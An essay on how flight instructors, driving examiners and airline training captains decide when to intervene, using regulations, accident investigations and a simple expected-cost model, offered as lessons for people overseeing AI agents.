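# Supervising a competent but fallible agent: lessons from flight instructors and driving examiners for overseeing AI agents

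## The supervisor's job at a second set of controls

Flight instructors, driving examiners and the captains who train other airline pilots do similar work. Each sits beside somebody who usually performs well, watches, and steps in when that person is about to do something dangerous. A supervisor is a person who watches another agent act and can correct it or take over. The operator is whoever is doing the task, such as a student pilot, a candidate on a driving test or, more recently, a machine such as an automated car or an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An intervention is anything the supervisor does that changes what the operator does, from saying "slow down" to seizing the controls.

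People have supervised human pilots and drivers long enough to produce rules, accident files and court judgments, but they have supervised AI agents for only a few years. Supervisors of AI agents can learn something from flight instructors and driving examiners, as long as they keep in mind how the jobs differ. The first difference is in what the supervisor can physically reach.

### What the supervisor can reach

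The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight instruction; Simulated instrument flight and certain flight tests* requires "fully functioning dual controls" in any aircraft used for flight instruction in the United States, except free balloons. It also allows an instructor to teach instrument flying in an airplane with a single control wheel that swings from one seat to the other, if the pilot already holds a private certificate and the instructor judges the flight safe.

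Lawyers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took ten years to settle what counts as dual controls. Byrne (1999), writing for the agency's chief counsel, explained that the rule exists so that the instructor can take over in an emergency, and concluded that the instructor needs some way to work the brakes, even if only a hand brake. The agency dropped the brakes from its definition the next year. FAA (2009) then concluded that the instructor must be able to reach the engine power control, though one lever within reach of both pilots is enough. The instructor must therefore be able to control pitch (nose up or down), roll (banking), yaw (nose left or right) and power (thrust), which is enough to fly the whole trip from the second seat. A training flight with an instructor on board who can reach these controls is dual instruction.

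A driving instructor has almost the opposite equipment from a flight instructor. According to PassMeFast, a driving-school company, the passenger's side has a brake and a clutch in a manual car and only a brake in an automatic. Some school cars also have a second accelerator, according to the learners' guide *Cockpit Drill*. There is normally no second steering wheel, so an instructor who wants to steer has to lean over and take hold of the learner's. The second pedals can reliably only stop the car, which is the one function the American aviation rule leaves out.

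The examiner on a British driving test may have less than that. *Using your own car for your test*, the official advice to candidates, requires dual controls in a hire car but not in a candidate's own car. If the car has an electric parking brake but no second brake pedal, the examiner can bring it to a controlled stop by applying the parking brake and holding it on, according to the examiners' guidance in *Particular types of vehicle and adaptations*. *Car driving test*, the main guidance for examiners, requires any pedal or lever that would let someone other than the driver work the accelerator to be removed or disabled. So the examiner can speak, brake by whatever means the car offers, and grab the wheel, but cannot accelerate, which may be what is needed when a learner crosses a junction too slowly in front of a lorry.

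The British rules are much stricter about what the examiner can see than about second pedals. The pedals are optional, but the car must have an extra interior mirror and give the examiner a clear view all round. The Polestar 4 and the convertible VW Beetle are banned from tests because they don't give that view.

### Teaching, testing and line training

The instructor must keep the flight safe and let the student learn, and these purposes can conflict. The FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* advises instructors to guard the controls at all times and be ready to take them, but also to avoid unnecessary interruptions when a learner is progressing normally. The conflict is sharpest in a student's first few landings, when the instructor must judge very quickly whether the student needs help, yet let the student fly the whole manoeuvre often enough to learn it. The FAA also tells instructors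 that people learn only if they are aware of their errors, so an instructor who fixes everything early leaves the student few errors to learn from.

An examiner's job is to measure how well the candidate drives. British examiners should intervene only when public safety, including their own and the candidate's, requires it. Under the guidance they are not "supervising", because the law uses that word for the person who must accompany a learner, and a candidate on test does not need one. They are still supervisors in the wider sense given above, since they watch and can act. If a candidate asks for help with reversing, *Car driving test* tells the examiner to reply that the test is meant to prove competence without a supervisor's help. The examiner must not get out to direct the car either. Help from an examiner would ruin the measurement, which is a greater loss than the little practice a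 learner misses when an instructor helps.

For the same reason, an examiner's intervention is itself a test result. The British test report records it as "examiner took action" (ETA), either verbal or physical. In American flight tests, a typical ground for failure is any act or omission by the applicant that forces the examiner to step in to keep the flight safe, according to CFI Notebook's *The Checkride*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Status and responsibilities of an examiner who is authorized by the Administrator*, the examiner is on board to observe the applicant's ability and is not normally the pilot in command, who has final legal authority over and responsibility for the flight. Examiners also know far less than instructors about the person beside them. A British car test lasts 38 to 40 minutes, usually with a stranger, while an instructor may have watched the same learner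 for months.

Airline training captains supervise pilots who already hold a licence, on flights with paying passengers. Europeans call this line flying under supervision. European rules do not specify who is fit to supervise, so *Line Training Captain/Commander* (2015), from Croatia's aviation regulator, the CCAA, recommends a standard. The supervising captain should have at least as much knowledge and ability as the pilots under supervision, solid experience on the aircraft type, and a qualification for whichever seat the job requires. In most cases the captain need not be a licensed instructor or examiner. Supervision ends when the pilot can do ordinary rostered work. ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, states this aim in its guidance for pilots returning after a break, and it advises airlines to fit the number of flights to the individual.

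American airlines have had a similar arrangement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) required a pilot in initial training to command a jet to complete 25 hours of operating experience under a check pilot, who was pilot in command and sat at a pilot's station. If a captain was only changing aircraft type, the check pilot could move back to the observer's seat once the captain had made two takeoffs and landings and shown that he was qualified. The supervisor could thus give up the controls only after seeing evidence of competence. Flight instructors give up more control when they send a student up alone for the first time. They then have at best a portable radio, and the FAA advises them not to talk on it during the last part of the landing approach.

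### Newer seats

A safety driver is employed to watch an automated car and take over if it makes a mistake. Safety drivers usually sit in the ordinary driver's seat, with the steering wheel and all the pedals, so they have more control over the car than any driving instructor does. Their work is more like a training captain's than an examiner's, because the traffic is real and their first duty is to get through it without hurting anyone. But they can't ask "have you seen that cyclist?" because they have no pupil to talk to.

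Someone who hands a task to an AI agent may watch its steps on a screen or leave to do something else. The user's controls are typically a way to stop the agent, a box for typing a correction, and approval prompts, in which the agent asks permission to carry out one action, such as deleting a file. Unlike a student pilot on final approach, an agent can halt at a prompt and wait for an answer.

### Two seconds behind a queue of cars

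A driving lesson illustrates most of the ideas needed to compare these jobs. A learner is driving at 30 miles an hour towards a queue of stationary cars. She has done this hundreds of times and always starts braking about 40 metres from the last car. Today she passes that point with her foot still on the accelerator.

Suppose the car needs 14 metres to stop under full braking. At about 13.4 metres per second, it will cover the other 26 metres in a little under two seconds, after which braking can no longer prevent a collision. Those two seconds are the recovery margin, the time left before an error can no longer be corrected. If the instructor needs 0.7 seconds to get a foot onto the second brake pedal, about one and a quarter seconds remain for noticing and deciding. The FAA tells flight instructors never to let a situation go beyond their own ability to perceive a problem, decide what to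 do and physically react, which in effect means protecting this margin.

The instructor can be wrong in two ways. If he brakes at once, the intervention may be needless because the learner was about to brake herself. She then loses some practice and perhaps some confidence, and neither of them will find out what she would have done. If he waits and she does nothing, he has missed an error. The level of danger or doubt at which he acts is his intervention threshold. Lowering it leads to fewer misses but more needless interventions, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both, he needs better information, such as a view of her feet, or more time, which in a car mostly means driving more slowly.

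This trade is much worse than it looks because real errors are rare. Suppose the learner fails to brake once in 1,000 approaches, and the instructor acts on 99 percent of those failures and on only 2 percent of the approaches where she would have braked in time. Over 10,000 approaches, he will catch nearly all of the 10 real failures but also brake needlessly about 200 times. Roughly 95 percent of his interventions will have been unnecessary, and the learner could reasonably think he steps in too readily. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever errors are much rarer than false alarms. The supervisor is then tempted to wait a little longer each time, which reduces the recovery margin.

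All this assumes that the instructor is paying attention. His attention can fail through the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. Late in a long afternoon, he may be looking straight at the queue and still be slow to notice that the car is not slowing down. It can also fail through complacency, which means checking a reliable operator less than the harm its errors can do warrants. A complacent instructor may be fresh at nine in the morning but looking at tomorrow's bookings because this learner always brakes. The two failures look the same from outside the car, because in both cases he doesn't brake in time, but a rest might help only the tired instructor. Looking away is not always complacent, since it makes sense to check a good driver less often than a bad one. It is hard to know how much less when a single miss can kill someone.

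### How rare the errors are, and who counts them

Kenny (2014), in *Accidents During Flight Instruction*, reviewed American accident reports for the Air Safety Institute, part of a pilots' association's foundation. He counted 2,401 accidents on instructional flights from 2002 to 2011. Airplanes had 5.78 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, of which 0.57 were fatal. At that rate, about one accident every 17,000 hours, an instructor who flew 800 hours a year would average more than twenty years between accidents, and even this figure includes flights that students made alone.

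Comparing solo and dual flights gives a rough idea of how much an instructor in the second seat reduces risk. Among beginners in airplanes, Kenny found 870 accidents on solo flights and 436 on dual ones. Nobody has reliable figures for how training hours divide between the two, but he calculates that if 80 percent of a typical student's hours are dual, the risk of an accident is eight times higher alone than with an instructor, and the risk of a fatal one is about twice as high. These figures are only suggestive of how much the instructor's ability to take the controls matters, because a student alone also lacks the instructor's advice and does not fly the same exercises.

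Records like these also have a built-in gap, because an event counts as an accident only if it seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. A botched landing that the instructor rescues at the last moment is left out. Accident files therefore contain many of the supervisors' worst misses, very few of their successes, and hardly any of their needless interventions. Kenny also found more than 300 training accidents, nearly all of them student solos, that federal investigators had misclassified as personal flights. The British ETA entry has the opposite gap. It records when an examiner acted, but cannot show whether the candidate would have braked half a second later.

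An experiment could close both gaps by staging the same error in front of many instructors and recording when each one reached for the controls. Researchers have run few such experiments on instructors. Most evidence on how instructors and examiners perform comes from accidents and official records, and the laboratory evidence on attention and trust comes largely from people doing other monitoring tasks.

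## Deciding when to step in

The instructor approaching the queue of cars needed to know roughly how much danger justified touching the brake. British driving examiners have more written guidance on this than most supervisors do. The *Guide to assessment and marking*, from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the test, gives them one scale for grading a fault and another for responding to it.

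### Four grades of fault

An examiner compares the candidate's driving with what a competent driver would do at that point on the road. At a junction, the candidate should check the mirrors, signal in good time, get into the right position, adjust speed and look for other traffic before going. Any departure from this is a fault, which the examiner grades by the size of the departure and the circumstances.

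The mildest faults are not worth recording because they are insignificant or matters of finesse, such as turning the steering wheel while the car is stationary or changing down through every gear on the way to a junction.

A driving fault is bad enough to record but doesn't compromise safety. In DVSA's junction example, the candidate looks before pulling out but misjudges the distance of an approaching vehicle, which has to slow down. A candidate can pass with up to 15 driving faults.

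A serious fault is potentially dangerous or breaks the law, and one is enough to fail. At the junction, the candidate pulls out without looking properly and doesn't know whether anyone is coming. A dangerous fault, which also means failure, involves actual danger to people or property. In DVSA's example, the candidate again pulls out without looking properly but also completely misjudges the speed and distance of an approaching vehicle, and the examiner has to prevent a collision.

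The serious and dangerous examples involve much the same mistake and differ mainly in whether another vehicle happened to be close. The candidate fails either way, but the examiner has to brake only in the dangerous example. Traffic alone doesn't make a fault dangerous, since elsewhere in the same guide DVSA lists pulling out into the path of other vehicles without looking as a serious fault. The examiner still has to judge how close the candidate came to danger.

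For borderline cases, DVSA suggests that examiners ask whether the fault alone would justify failing the candidate if the rest of the drive had been perfect. If so, it is serious. They can also ask whether they could defend failing the candidate over it if it were the sixteenth driving fault. If not, it isn't worth recording. Repetition can also make a driving fault serious, as when a candidate habitually neglects the mirrors.

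### From advice to the brake pedal

The examiner's responses differ mainly in urgency. The examiner gives advice when a fault poses no immediate danger. In an example from *Car driving test*, another vehicle pulls in front of a candidate who is practising reversing at the roadside, and the examiner should advise the candidate to reverse further back for a clear view ahead. A verbal ETA is for a situation that will become dangerous unless the examiner speaks at once, such as by shouting "stop" when the candidate starts to roll out in front of a van. In a physical ETA, the examiner uses the pedals or takes hold of the wheel, as in DVSA's example of the dangerous fault at a junction.

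DVSA tells examiners to wait until an event is over before marking a fault, but they can't wait that long to brake. The guide deals with this by counting a dangerous fault whatever the examiner did about it, so an examiner has no reason to delay braking just to prove that the danger was real.

A candidate fails for one serious fault, one dangerous fault or 16 driving faults. An ETA alone is not a ground for failing, and the examiner marks the fault alongside it. Suppose the examiner asks a safety question that needs only a spoken answer, but the candidate insists on demonstrating and starts the car in gear. If the examiner has to act, the report will show an ETA and a serious fault for failing to take precautions.

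DVSA says that, besides preventing danger, examiners may need to stop a candidate from breaking the law at a traffic light or exceeding a speed limit, and that the tolerance above the limit must be "quite small". When a candidate follows another car dangerously closely, the examiner should act to widen the gap without waiting for the car ahead to brake.

### One test in eight

Examiners physically intervened to avoid a dangerous incident in one in eight driving tests, according to *Driving test statistics* (2022), a bulletin from the driving instructors' association MSA GB. The bulletin describes this as an increase but gives neither the earlier rate nor the exact months covered. It is four years old and leaves out verbal interventions.

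A test lasts about 39 minutes, so one in eight means one test with a physical intervention for roughly every five hours of driving. MSA GB also reports 836,952 tests between May and October 2022. If the rate held throughout, examiners took the controls in about 105,000 of them. If all those candidates failed, and October's pass rate of 47.9 percent applied to the whole period, they made up about a quarter of the failures.

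Interventions are therefore routine for British examiners. We can't tell from the intervention rate whether candidates had become worse or examiners had become quicker to act. MSA GB used the falling pass rate to remind learners not to take the test before they were ready, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

An older official count covers a much rarer event, tests that candidates failed "in the interests of public safety". The DSA, the agency that then ran the driving test, counted 9,418 of these in 2011, up from 6,097 in 2010. Most of the rise was in cars without dual controls, where the number went from 1,681 to 4,381. Examiners without a brake pedal may stop a bad drive sooner, but testing that would require knowing how many candidates brought each kind of car and whether the agency had changed its recording methods.

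### Letting a student pilot go partway into a mistake

Flight instructors can let an error continue so that the student learns from it, a reason examiners don't have. According to Plane & Pilot's *Counting On The Instructor*, an older edition of the FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* suggested that, when it is safe, instructors should often let a student get some way into a mistake and then work out how to recover, rather than taking over immediately. The handbook's example is a weight-shift aircraft, which the pilot turns left by moving a bar to the right. Beginners tend to push the bar the wrong way, and seeing the result helps them understand how the aircraft behaves.

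The FAA is more guarded in its current chapter on flying lessons. It wants students to get a procedure right the first time, and instructors to correct unsafe practices in a "positive and timely way". But it also has instructors create difficulties on purpose. Distraction causes many accidental stalls, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The instructor might therefore drop a pencil during a manoeuvre and ask the student to pick it up. If the student then lets the speed drop, the error happens at a height and time the instructor chose.

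AOPA's *CFI to CFI*, a column for flight instructors from an American pilots' association, recommends more restraint as the student gains experience. A beginner who has no idea what to do learns nothing from being left to struggle, whereas a more advanced student needs to make mistakes and correct them unaided, repeatedly. Morey (2023), who has more than 15,000 hours of instructing, writes in *The balancing act… When should an instructor take the controls?* that he also steps in earlier with beginners, because letting poor technique continue reinforces it. He sometimes does so without taking the controls. If a student taxis with the brakes on and the engine running fast, for example, he suggests a gentle reminder to close the throttle first.

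### Two fatal accidents

On 17 February 2009, a Cirrus SR20 crashed at Deltona, Florida, killing a 23-year-old instructor and a 30-year-old pilot on their second local lesson together. The instructor had taught for about 1,300 hours. According to flight data described by Plane & Pilot, the aircraft was at about 3,100 feet and slowing to 50 knots at low power. It rolled left, right and left again, and six seconds after the first roll it was spinning, meaning it was stalled and rotating as it fell. The recording ended 27 seconds later.

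The SR20 carries a parachute for the whole aircraft. Its manual calls for at least 3,000 feet above the ground, to leave the crew time to recover from an accidental spin or use the parachute. Witnesses saw the parachute come out just before the aircraft dropped from view, but it never fully opened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed the pilot under instruction for losing airspeed. According to the finding on Aviation Safety Network, the instructor's "inadequate supervision" contributed, as did both pilots' failure to deploy the parachute higher up. The instructor could have taken over before the aircraft stalled and, for some time after the spin began, could still have pulled the parachute handle.

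The other accident happened at Payson, Utah, on 17 November 2010. A Diamond DA20 spun into a driveway, killing a 34-year-old instructor and her 25-year-old student, who had flown together 28 times. They were preparing for his last internal check before the private pilot test. The practice area overhead ran from about 2,500 to 5,500 feet above the ground, and the aircraft was below radar coverage.

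The NTSB blamed both pilots for losing speed in slow flight, and the instructor for "delayed or improper remedial actions". GA Crash Analysis' *Stall / Spin · NTSB WPR11FA050* also lists the flight school's inadequate safety programme as a contributing factor. About two weeks before the accident, the same instructor had recovered from an accidental spin after one turn, with another student on board. The aircraft, a DA20, is approved for spins, and AOPA's *Accident leads to systematic look at CFI proficiency* describes her failure to recover as puzzling. Her seat belts were undone, and investigators could not establish why.

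Neither aircraft had a voice or video recorder, so nobody knows when either instructor noticed the problem or whether they were holding back on purpose. The evidence therefore doesn't show that these instructors let a student go too far into a mistake. "Delayed or improper" also covers both acting late, which calls for a lower intervention threshold, and applying the wrong recovery in good time, which calls for more practice at spins.

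### Putting a number on the threshold

A simple comparison of expected costs turns the threshold into a number. Let *p* be the chance that the operator will not recover unaided, *H* the harm if that happens, and *C* the cost of stepping in, including lost practice and confidence. Doing nothing costs *pH* on average. Stepping in costs *C*, if we assume for now that it always works. The supervisor should therefore act when

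*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

If *C* is 1 and *H* is 200, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5 percent. A supervisor who intervenes at exactly that level can expect 199 needless interventions for each one that prevents harm, and the benefits will just offset the drawbacks.

The learner who forgot to brake failed on one approach in 1,000, or 0.1 percent. That is below the threshold, so her instructor shouldn't brake on every approach as a precaution. But he acted only when something looked wrong, and about 10 of his 210 interventions were necessary. The chance of a real failure when he intervened was therefore nearly 5 percent, almost ten times the threshold. Although about 95 percent of his interventions were unnecessary, he was right to make them, because over 10,000 approaches they did 210 units of harm and prevented almost 2,000.

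Several factors that Morey lists fit into the same formula. A more competent student has a lower *p*. His "disaster factor" is *H*, and it explains why he can accept a poor manoeuvre around a landmark but not a poor landing. He would also give a student less leeway in a taildragger, an aeroplane with its third wheel at the back, because it is harder to land.

The formula is less precise than it looks, because there are no agreed values for *C* or *H*. A ratio of *H* to *C* of 200 might suit a scraped bumper. If waiting could kill two people and stepping in would only spoil one exercise, a ratio of a million seems closer, and the threshold falls to one in a million. An instructor who followed that rule would hardly ever let a student land. Students do learn to land, so the formula must leave something out.

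### What waiting costs

The formula compares acting now with never acting. Usually the supervisor can also watch for another moment and act then if the operator has not recovered. Suppose that an intervention now is certain to work, and that a slightly later one works with probability *s*. If the operator recovers in the meantime, waiting has cost nothing. If not, the supervisor pays *C* after all, and also suffers *H* whenever the late rescue fails. The average cost of waiting is then

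*p* × [*C* + (1 − *s*)*H*].

Waiting is better as long as this is less than *C*, which happens when

1 − *s* < (*C*/*H*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left side is the chance that a late rescue fails. With the instructor's *p* of 5 percent and *H* still at 200, acting now is much better than never acting, but waiting is better still if the late rescue has at least a 90.5 percent chance of working. If the operator is more likely to need help, the rescue has to be more reliable to justify waiting. It needs a 98 percent chance of working when *p* is 20 percent, and 99.5 percent when *p* is 50 percent. If *H* is a million and *p* is 5 percent, it needs about a 99.998 percent chance.

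A flight instructor can let a student make a potentially fatal mistake, provided that a later rescue is almost certain. This is why height matters so much in training, and why "safety permitting" is the most important part of the FAA's old advice. It may be worth watching a wobble in slow flight for a few seconds when there are thousands of feet to spare, but not just above the runway, even if the student is equally likely to correct it.

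In the car, the instructor had about one and a quarter seconds to notice and decide before his foot had to start moving. He could watch for the first half-second with almost no added risk, because he could still stop the car. After one and a quarter seconds, he could only make the collision less severe. Because his chance of preventing it dropped so sharply at that point, his main task was to know when that point would come.

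Aircraft can reach that point very quickly. Fear of Landing's *Fatal SR22 Stall on Final at Barwick LaFayette* describes a Cirrus SR22 banked 48 degrees to the left, with its nose high, as it turned to land. One second later it was banked 74 degrees to the right and spinning into the ground. In NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a June 2021 accident at Truckee, California, the student recalls the stall warning going off during takeoff and the instructor deploying the parachute, the last resort. One of them died and the other was seriously injured. GA Crash Analysis' *Mechanical & Engine Failure · NTSB WPR21FA228* reports that investigators still attributed the accident partly to the instructor's "delayed remedial action".

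The edge also depends on the supervisor's skill. Morey estimates that an instructor needs about 100 hours in an unfamiliar aircraft to become comfortable, and will tend to take the controls early until then. This is sensible under the formula, because a less practised rescuer has a lower *s* at every moment. The runway matters too. An instructor can wait longer over a 10,000-foot runway than over a short gravel strip, because there is room to correct a bad landing.

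Waiting also gives the supervisor information that is useful later. The FAA wants an instructor to see a student perform consistently without help, from preflight to engine shutdown, before sending the student up alone. An instructor who corrects every error early will never see such a flight and will have to guess what the student can do alone.

A supervisor can get some of that information without waiting. In one FAA exercise, the student says aloud what to do while doing it. The instructor can then tell whether an error comes from a misunderstanding or from poor physical control, and may hear the misunderstanding before the student acts on it. This improves the estimate of *p* without using up any recovery margin. An AI agent's approval prompt similarly shows the supervisor the next step before it happens.

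The formula for waiting also has a weakness, because it assumes that watching a moment longer will show whether the operator is recovering, and that the supervisor knows how fast *s* is falling. A supervisor who underestimates that speed will feel in control until it is too late to step in.

### Why examiners speak later

An instructor can say "mirrors" with almost no downside. If an examiner said it, they could no longer tell whether the candidate would have checked the mirrors unprompted, so examiners have to stay silent through many errors that an instructor would talk the learner through. An examiner can still say a few words to reassure a nervous candidate, because reassurance doesn't tell the candidate how to drive.

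British instructors switch between these thresholds when they run practice tests. DVSA's *Carry out mock driving tests for your pupils* tells them to avoid giving any instruction, save their feedback for the end, and stop the test early if the driving becomes dangerous. An instructor should therefore wait until the end to mention a missed mirror check that they would have commented on immediately during a lesson, because speaking up does more harm during a test.

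Instructors and examiners should be more alike in how they decide to take the controls. A collision does as much harm during a test as during a lesson, and far more harm than a spoiled test. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) held pilot examiners to the same rule as instructors, which was never to let a flight develop faster than they could react.

Although an examiner should speak later than an instructor, there is a case for braking sooner. The examiner usually doesn't know the candidate, so is less able to tell whether they always brake late. The car may have no second brake pedal, which makes a late rescue less likely to work. And the examiner isn't there to teach, so has no reason to wait so that the candidate can learn from the mistake.

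That argument needs care with experienced drivers. People who have lost their licence may have to pass an extended test to get it back, and most have driven for years. DVSA reminds examiners that these candidates may safely pull out into gaps that a novice should not take, and should not be penalised for it. An examiner who judged those gaps by a novice's abilities would overestimate *p* and brake unnecessarily.

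### How far supervisors agree

DVSA trains its examiners to a uniform standard and checks their work. The FAA asks each instructor to be consistent, since a student will be confused if the same error is acceptable one day and not the next. Morey assumes that instructors will differ from one another. He advises students to discuss beforehand when the instructor will take over, and to find someone else if they can't agree. A student who wants more time to sort out mistakes should look for an instructor with a lot of experience in the type of aircraft they'll be flying.

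Pass rates are a poor guide to how much supervisors differ. The Driving Standards Agency (DSA) released figures showing how many tests each examiner at the Worcester test centre conducted in 2011/12 and how many candidates passed. But examiners see different candidates on different roads, and two examiners with identical pass rates may brake at quite different moments. A proper comparison would require all of them to judge the same drive.

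Agreement among examiners wouldn't prove that they were right. TRL's *Equality in the driving test*, a study for DVSA, points out that men pass the practical test more often than women but have a higher risk of injury collisions once they start driving. Examiners could agree on what they saw in a 39-minute test and still miss much of what makes a driver dangerous afterwards.

The hardest quantity to measure is *p*. Video of ordinary lessons can show how long the instructor takes to speak after a hazard appears, and how much longer to brake, but not what the learner would have done without help. Instructors don't see this either, so they find out when waiting was safe but not when braking was unnecessary.

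## Time to recover and the transfer of control

A supervisor who chooses to wait risks leaving too little time for a rescue. They have to notice the error, decide to act, take control and correct the error before the car or aircraft hits something. The recovery margin has to cover the first three steps, because the correction, like the hard braking in the driving lesson, takes time of its own.

Aircraft often allow more time than cars. An aircraft that is 500 feet up and descending at 1,200 feet a minute will reach the ground in 25 seconds if the descent rate holds. Suppose its engines are idling and it needs eight seconds to stop descending after someone opens the throttles. The recovery margin is then 17 seconds. A supervisor who notices the problem after ten seconds, decides in three and reaches the throttles in one has three seconds to spare. If noticing alone took 17 seconds, there would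 be no time left to decide or act.

The eight seconds are an assumption, and an aircraft that was also losing speed would have less time, because it needs speed to stop descending. The height and descent rate come from NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. The instructor on that flight took roughly 17 seconds to notice that the aircraft was too slow, according to Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*.

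### Asiana flight 214

Asiana Airlines flight 214 arrived at San Francisco from Seoul on 6 July 2013 with 291 passengers. A captain new to the Boeing 777 was flying from the left seat as part of his training, while an instructor, who was pilot in command, monitored him from the right seat.

Both men were experienced pilots in unfamiliar roles. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), the trainee had 9,684 flight hours and had been a captain on two other aircraft types, but had flown the 777 for only 33.5 hours. The instructor had 3,208 hours in the 777, but he had qualified as an instructor 24 days earlier and this was his first trip in that role.

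Three other instructors had already flown with the trainee. One thought him above average, and another said that nothing stood out. The third found him badly prepared and worried that he wasn't taking advice seriously, but was not too concerned because the trainee still had more supervised flights ahead. The next instructor can use a concern like that to make the flight safer only if he or she hears about it.

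On his earlier training flights in the 777, the trainee had followed a radio beam called a glideslope, which shows pilots the correct descent path. San Francisco's was out of service. He had never landed the 777 without one outside a simulator, and he told investigators that he felt stressed about it. He also feared failing the training flight if the four lights beside the runway all turned red, which would mean he was far too low.

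The trainee's first problem was that the aircraft drifted above the proper path after air traffic control told the crew to keep to 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The instructor remarked, "This seems a little high." The trainee asked if he meant too high and steepened the descent, and then neither spoke for 21 seconds. The trainee eased the descent again too early, and they passed the final approach fix, a checkpoint 5.4 nautical miles out, 450 feet above its published minimum altitude. Boeing's test pilots later tried the approach from that point in a simulator and could not make it stable by 500 feet without exceeding the airline's limits on descent rate. The best time for a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing and climb away to try again, was therefore several miles from the runway, when nothing yet looked dangerous.

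To descend faster, the trainee selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start climbing, because he had already entered a higher altitude in case of a go-around. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, into a mode in which it no longer controlled speed, though the trainee believed it still did. He had selected the autopilot mode without announcing it, while the instructor was busy with the flaps. Neither of them noticed that the autothrottle had changed mode, nor did a relief first officer watching from a third seat.

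Asiana's rules required a go-around if the approach was not stable at 500 feet. At that point the aircraft was only slightly high, and its speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots. But it was descending at 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700, and the engines were still idling. The instructor told the trainee that they were on the glidepath. According to Flying's *Asiana 214 Crash*, they were 34 seconds from impact, longer than the 25 seconds in the calculation because the descent slowed on the way down.

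At about 220 feet, all four runway lights were red. The instructor said "It's low", which could have referred to the speed or the height. The trainee apparently took it to mean height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. Nobody mentioned speed until about nine seconds before impact, the head of the NTSB told reporters (Mendoza, 2013, *NTSB*). An alarm had sounded by then, and the instructor moved the thrust levers four seconds after the alarm (Los Angeles Times, 2014). The aircraft was then at about 90 feet, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*. The engines took time to speed up, and at 39 feet they were still turning more slowly than they should on a normal approach. The instructor called for a go-around about three seconds before the main wheels and the rear of the fuselage hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously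 injured.

### What investigators found, and what they could only suggest

The NTSB listed the instructor's inadequate supervision among the contributing factors. Its investigators thought that the trainee needed more active coaching and that the instructor did not intervene in time. The instructor had also never supervised a trainee on an airline flight while an experienced instructor observed him, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the agency asked Asiana to have a more experienced instructor observe each new instructor until the new instructor was proficient.

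Investigators also concluded that the lesson had blurred the two pilots' roles. The instructor started more actions than a monitoring pilot normally would, and the trainee was more deferential than a captain at the controls normally is. This disrupted the routine of announcing each mode change, and an announcement might have drawn the instructor's attention to the autopilot.

It is less clear why the pilots waited once they knew they were in trouble. They noticed their low speed and height at about 200 feet but did not begin a go-around until they were below 100, roughly seven seconds later at a descent rate of 900 feet a minute. One possible explanation is that each thought the other should start the go-around, perhaps because the airline's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority. Rosenkrans reports that investigators considered this explanation, along with surprise and unclear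 communication. The explanation relies on what the pilots remembered thinking.

The NTSB said that practice in supervising would have made the instructor more aware of how unpredictable trainees can be. It also noted in its report that crews continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to a landing, so carrying on at 500 feet was ordinary behaviour among airline pilots, not just new instructors. More practice might have led him to coach more actively or act sooner, but nobody can say how many seconds sooner, or whether that would have saved the flight.

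### Taking over at 100 feet

The cockpit recorder on flight 214 captured what each pilot said. Light aircraft often have no recorder, and without one the two people on board may disagree about the last few seconds. AOPA's *Who's in charge here?* describes a July 2019 accident in Florida, in which an instructor showed a commercial pilot training to become an instructor an emergency descent towards a field, then asked him to try one.

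According to the instructor, the student slowed down too much at about 200 feet. The instructor said he told him three times to recover, without result, and took the controls at 100 feet, too late to stop the aircraft sinking into the ground. The student said that he was too fast to reach the field, called for a go-around at 200 feet and was about to add full power when the instructor told him to reach the field by whatever means necessary. He agreed that the instructor took over at about 100 feet, but said that the instructor manoeuvred too aggressively and stalled the aircraft just above the ground.

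Aviation Accidents App's *Aviation Accident Summary GAA19CA412* reproduces the federal record of what is evidently the same accident, in a Cessna 172 at Elkton on 14 July. The factual part gives only the instructor's account, so it can't settle the disagreement, but it adds that the aircraft was flying at about 50 knots when he took over. Both people survived, according to Aviation Safety Network.

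In both accounts, the aircraft descended about 100 feet while either the instructor or the student wanted to climb away. If the instructor's account is right, he used that height repeating an instruction that had already failed. A spoken intervention takes little effort when it works, but the supervisor has to wait to find out whether it has, and each repetition adds another wait. If the student's account is right, the person with less authority had the better judgement and gave way. He had been unhappy about the low manoeuvre before it began, but he deferred to the instructor. The examiner apparently wanted applicants to descend to 50 feet, and the instructor knew this.

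AOPA thinks this sort of deference is common in advanced training, where both people can fly and each assumes the other knows the limits. Two-thirds of fatal training accidents happen in advanced training, and an instructor is on board in 94 percent of those. The risk per hour is unknown because nobody knows how many hours pilots spend in advanced training, but AOPA believes beginners' lessons make up most of the flying done in training.

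### Using the wrong control

A supervisor can notice an error and act quickly but still fail to correct it. On 3 April 2024, a student in Alabama was practising takeoffs from a slope in a TH-1H, the US Air Force's training version of the Huey helicopter. He had 4.5 hours in the type, and the instructor evaluating him had more than 1,800. To take off from a slope, the pilot raises the lower skid until the helicopter is level, then lifts off.

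Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Bell TH-1H Iroquois 74-22313, Wednesday 3 April 2024* describes an accident in which a student raised a helicopter's left skid too far. The student thought he was level when the helicopter was leaning 2 to 5 degrees to the right. He then thought it was sliding left and leaned it further right, to between 6 and 10 degrees. The instructor tried to move it back to the left, without effect. The student believed he had stopped the slide and was level, so he added power to lift off. The helicopter rolled onto its right side and the rotor hit the ground. All four people on board escaped with minor injuries.

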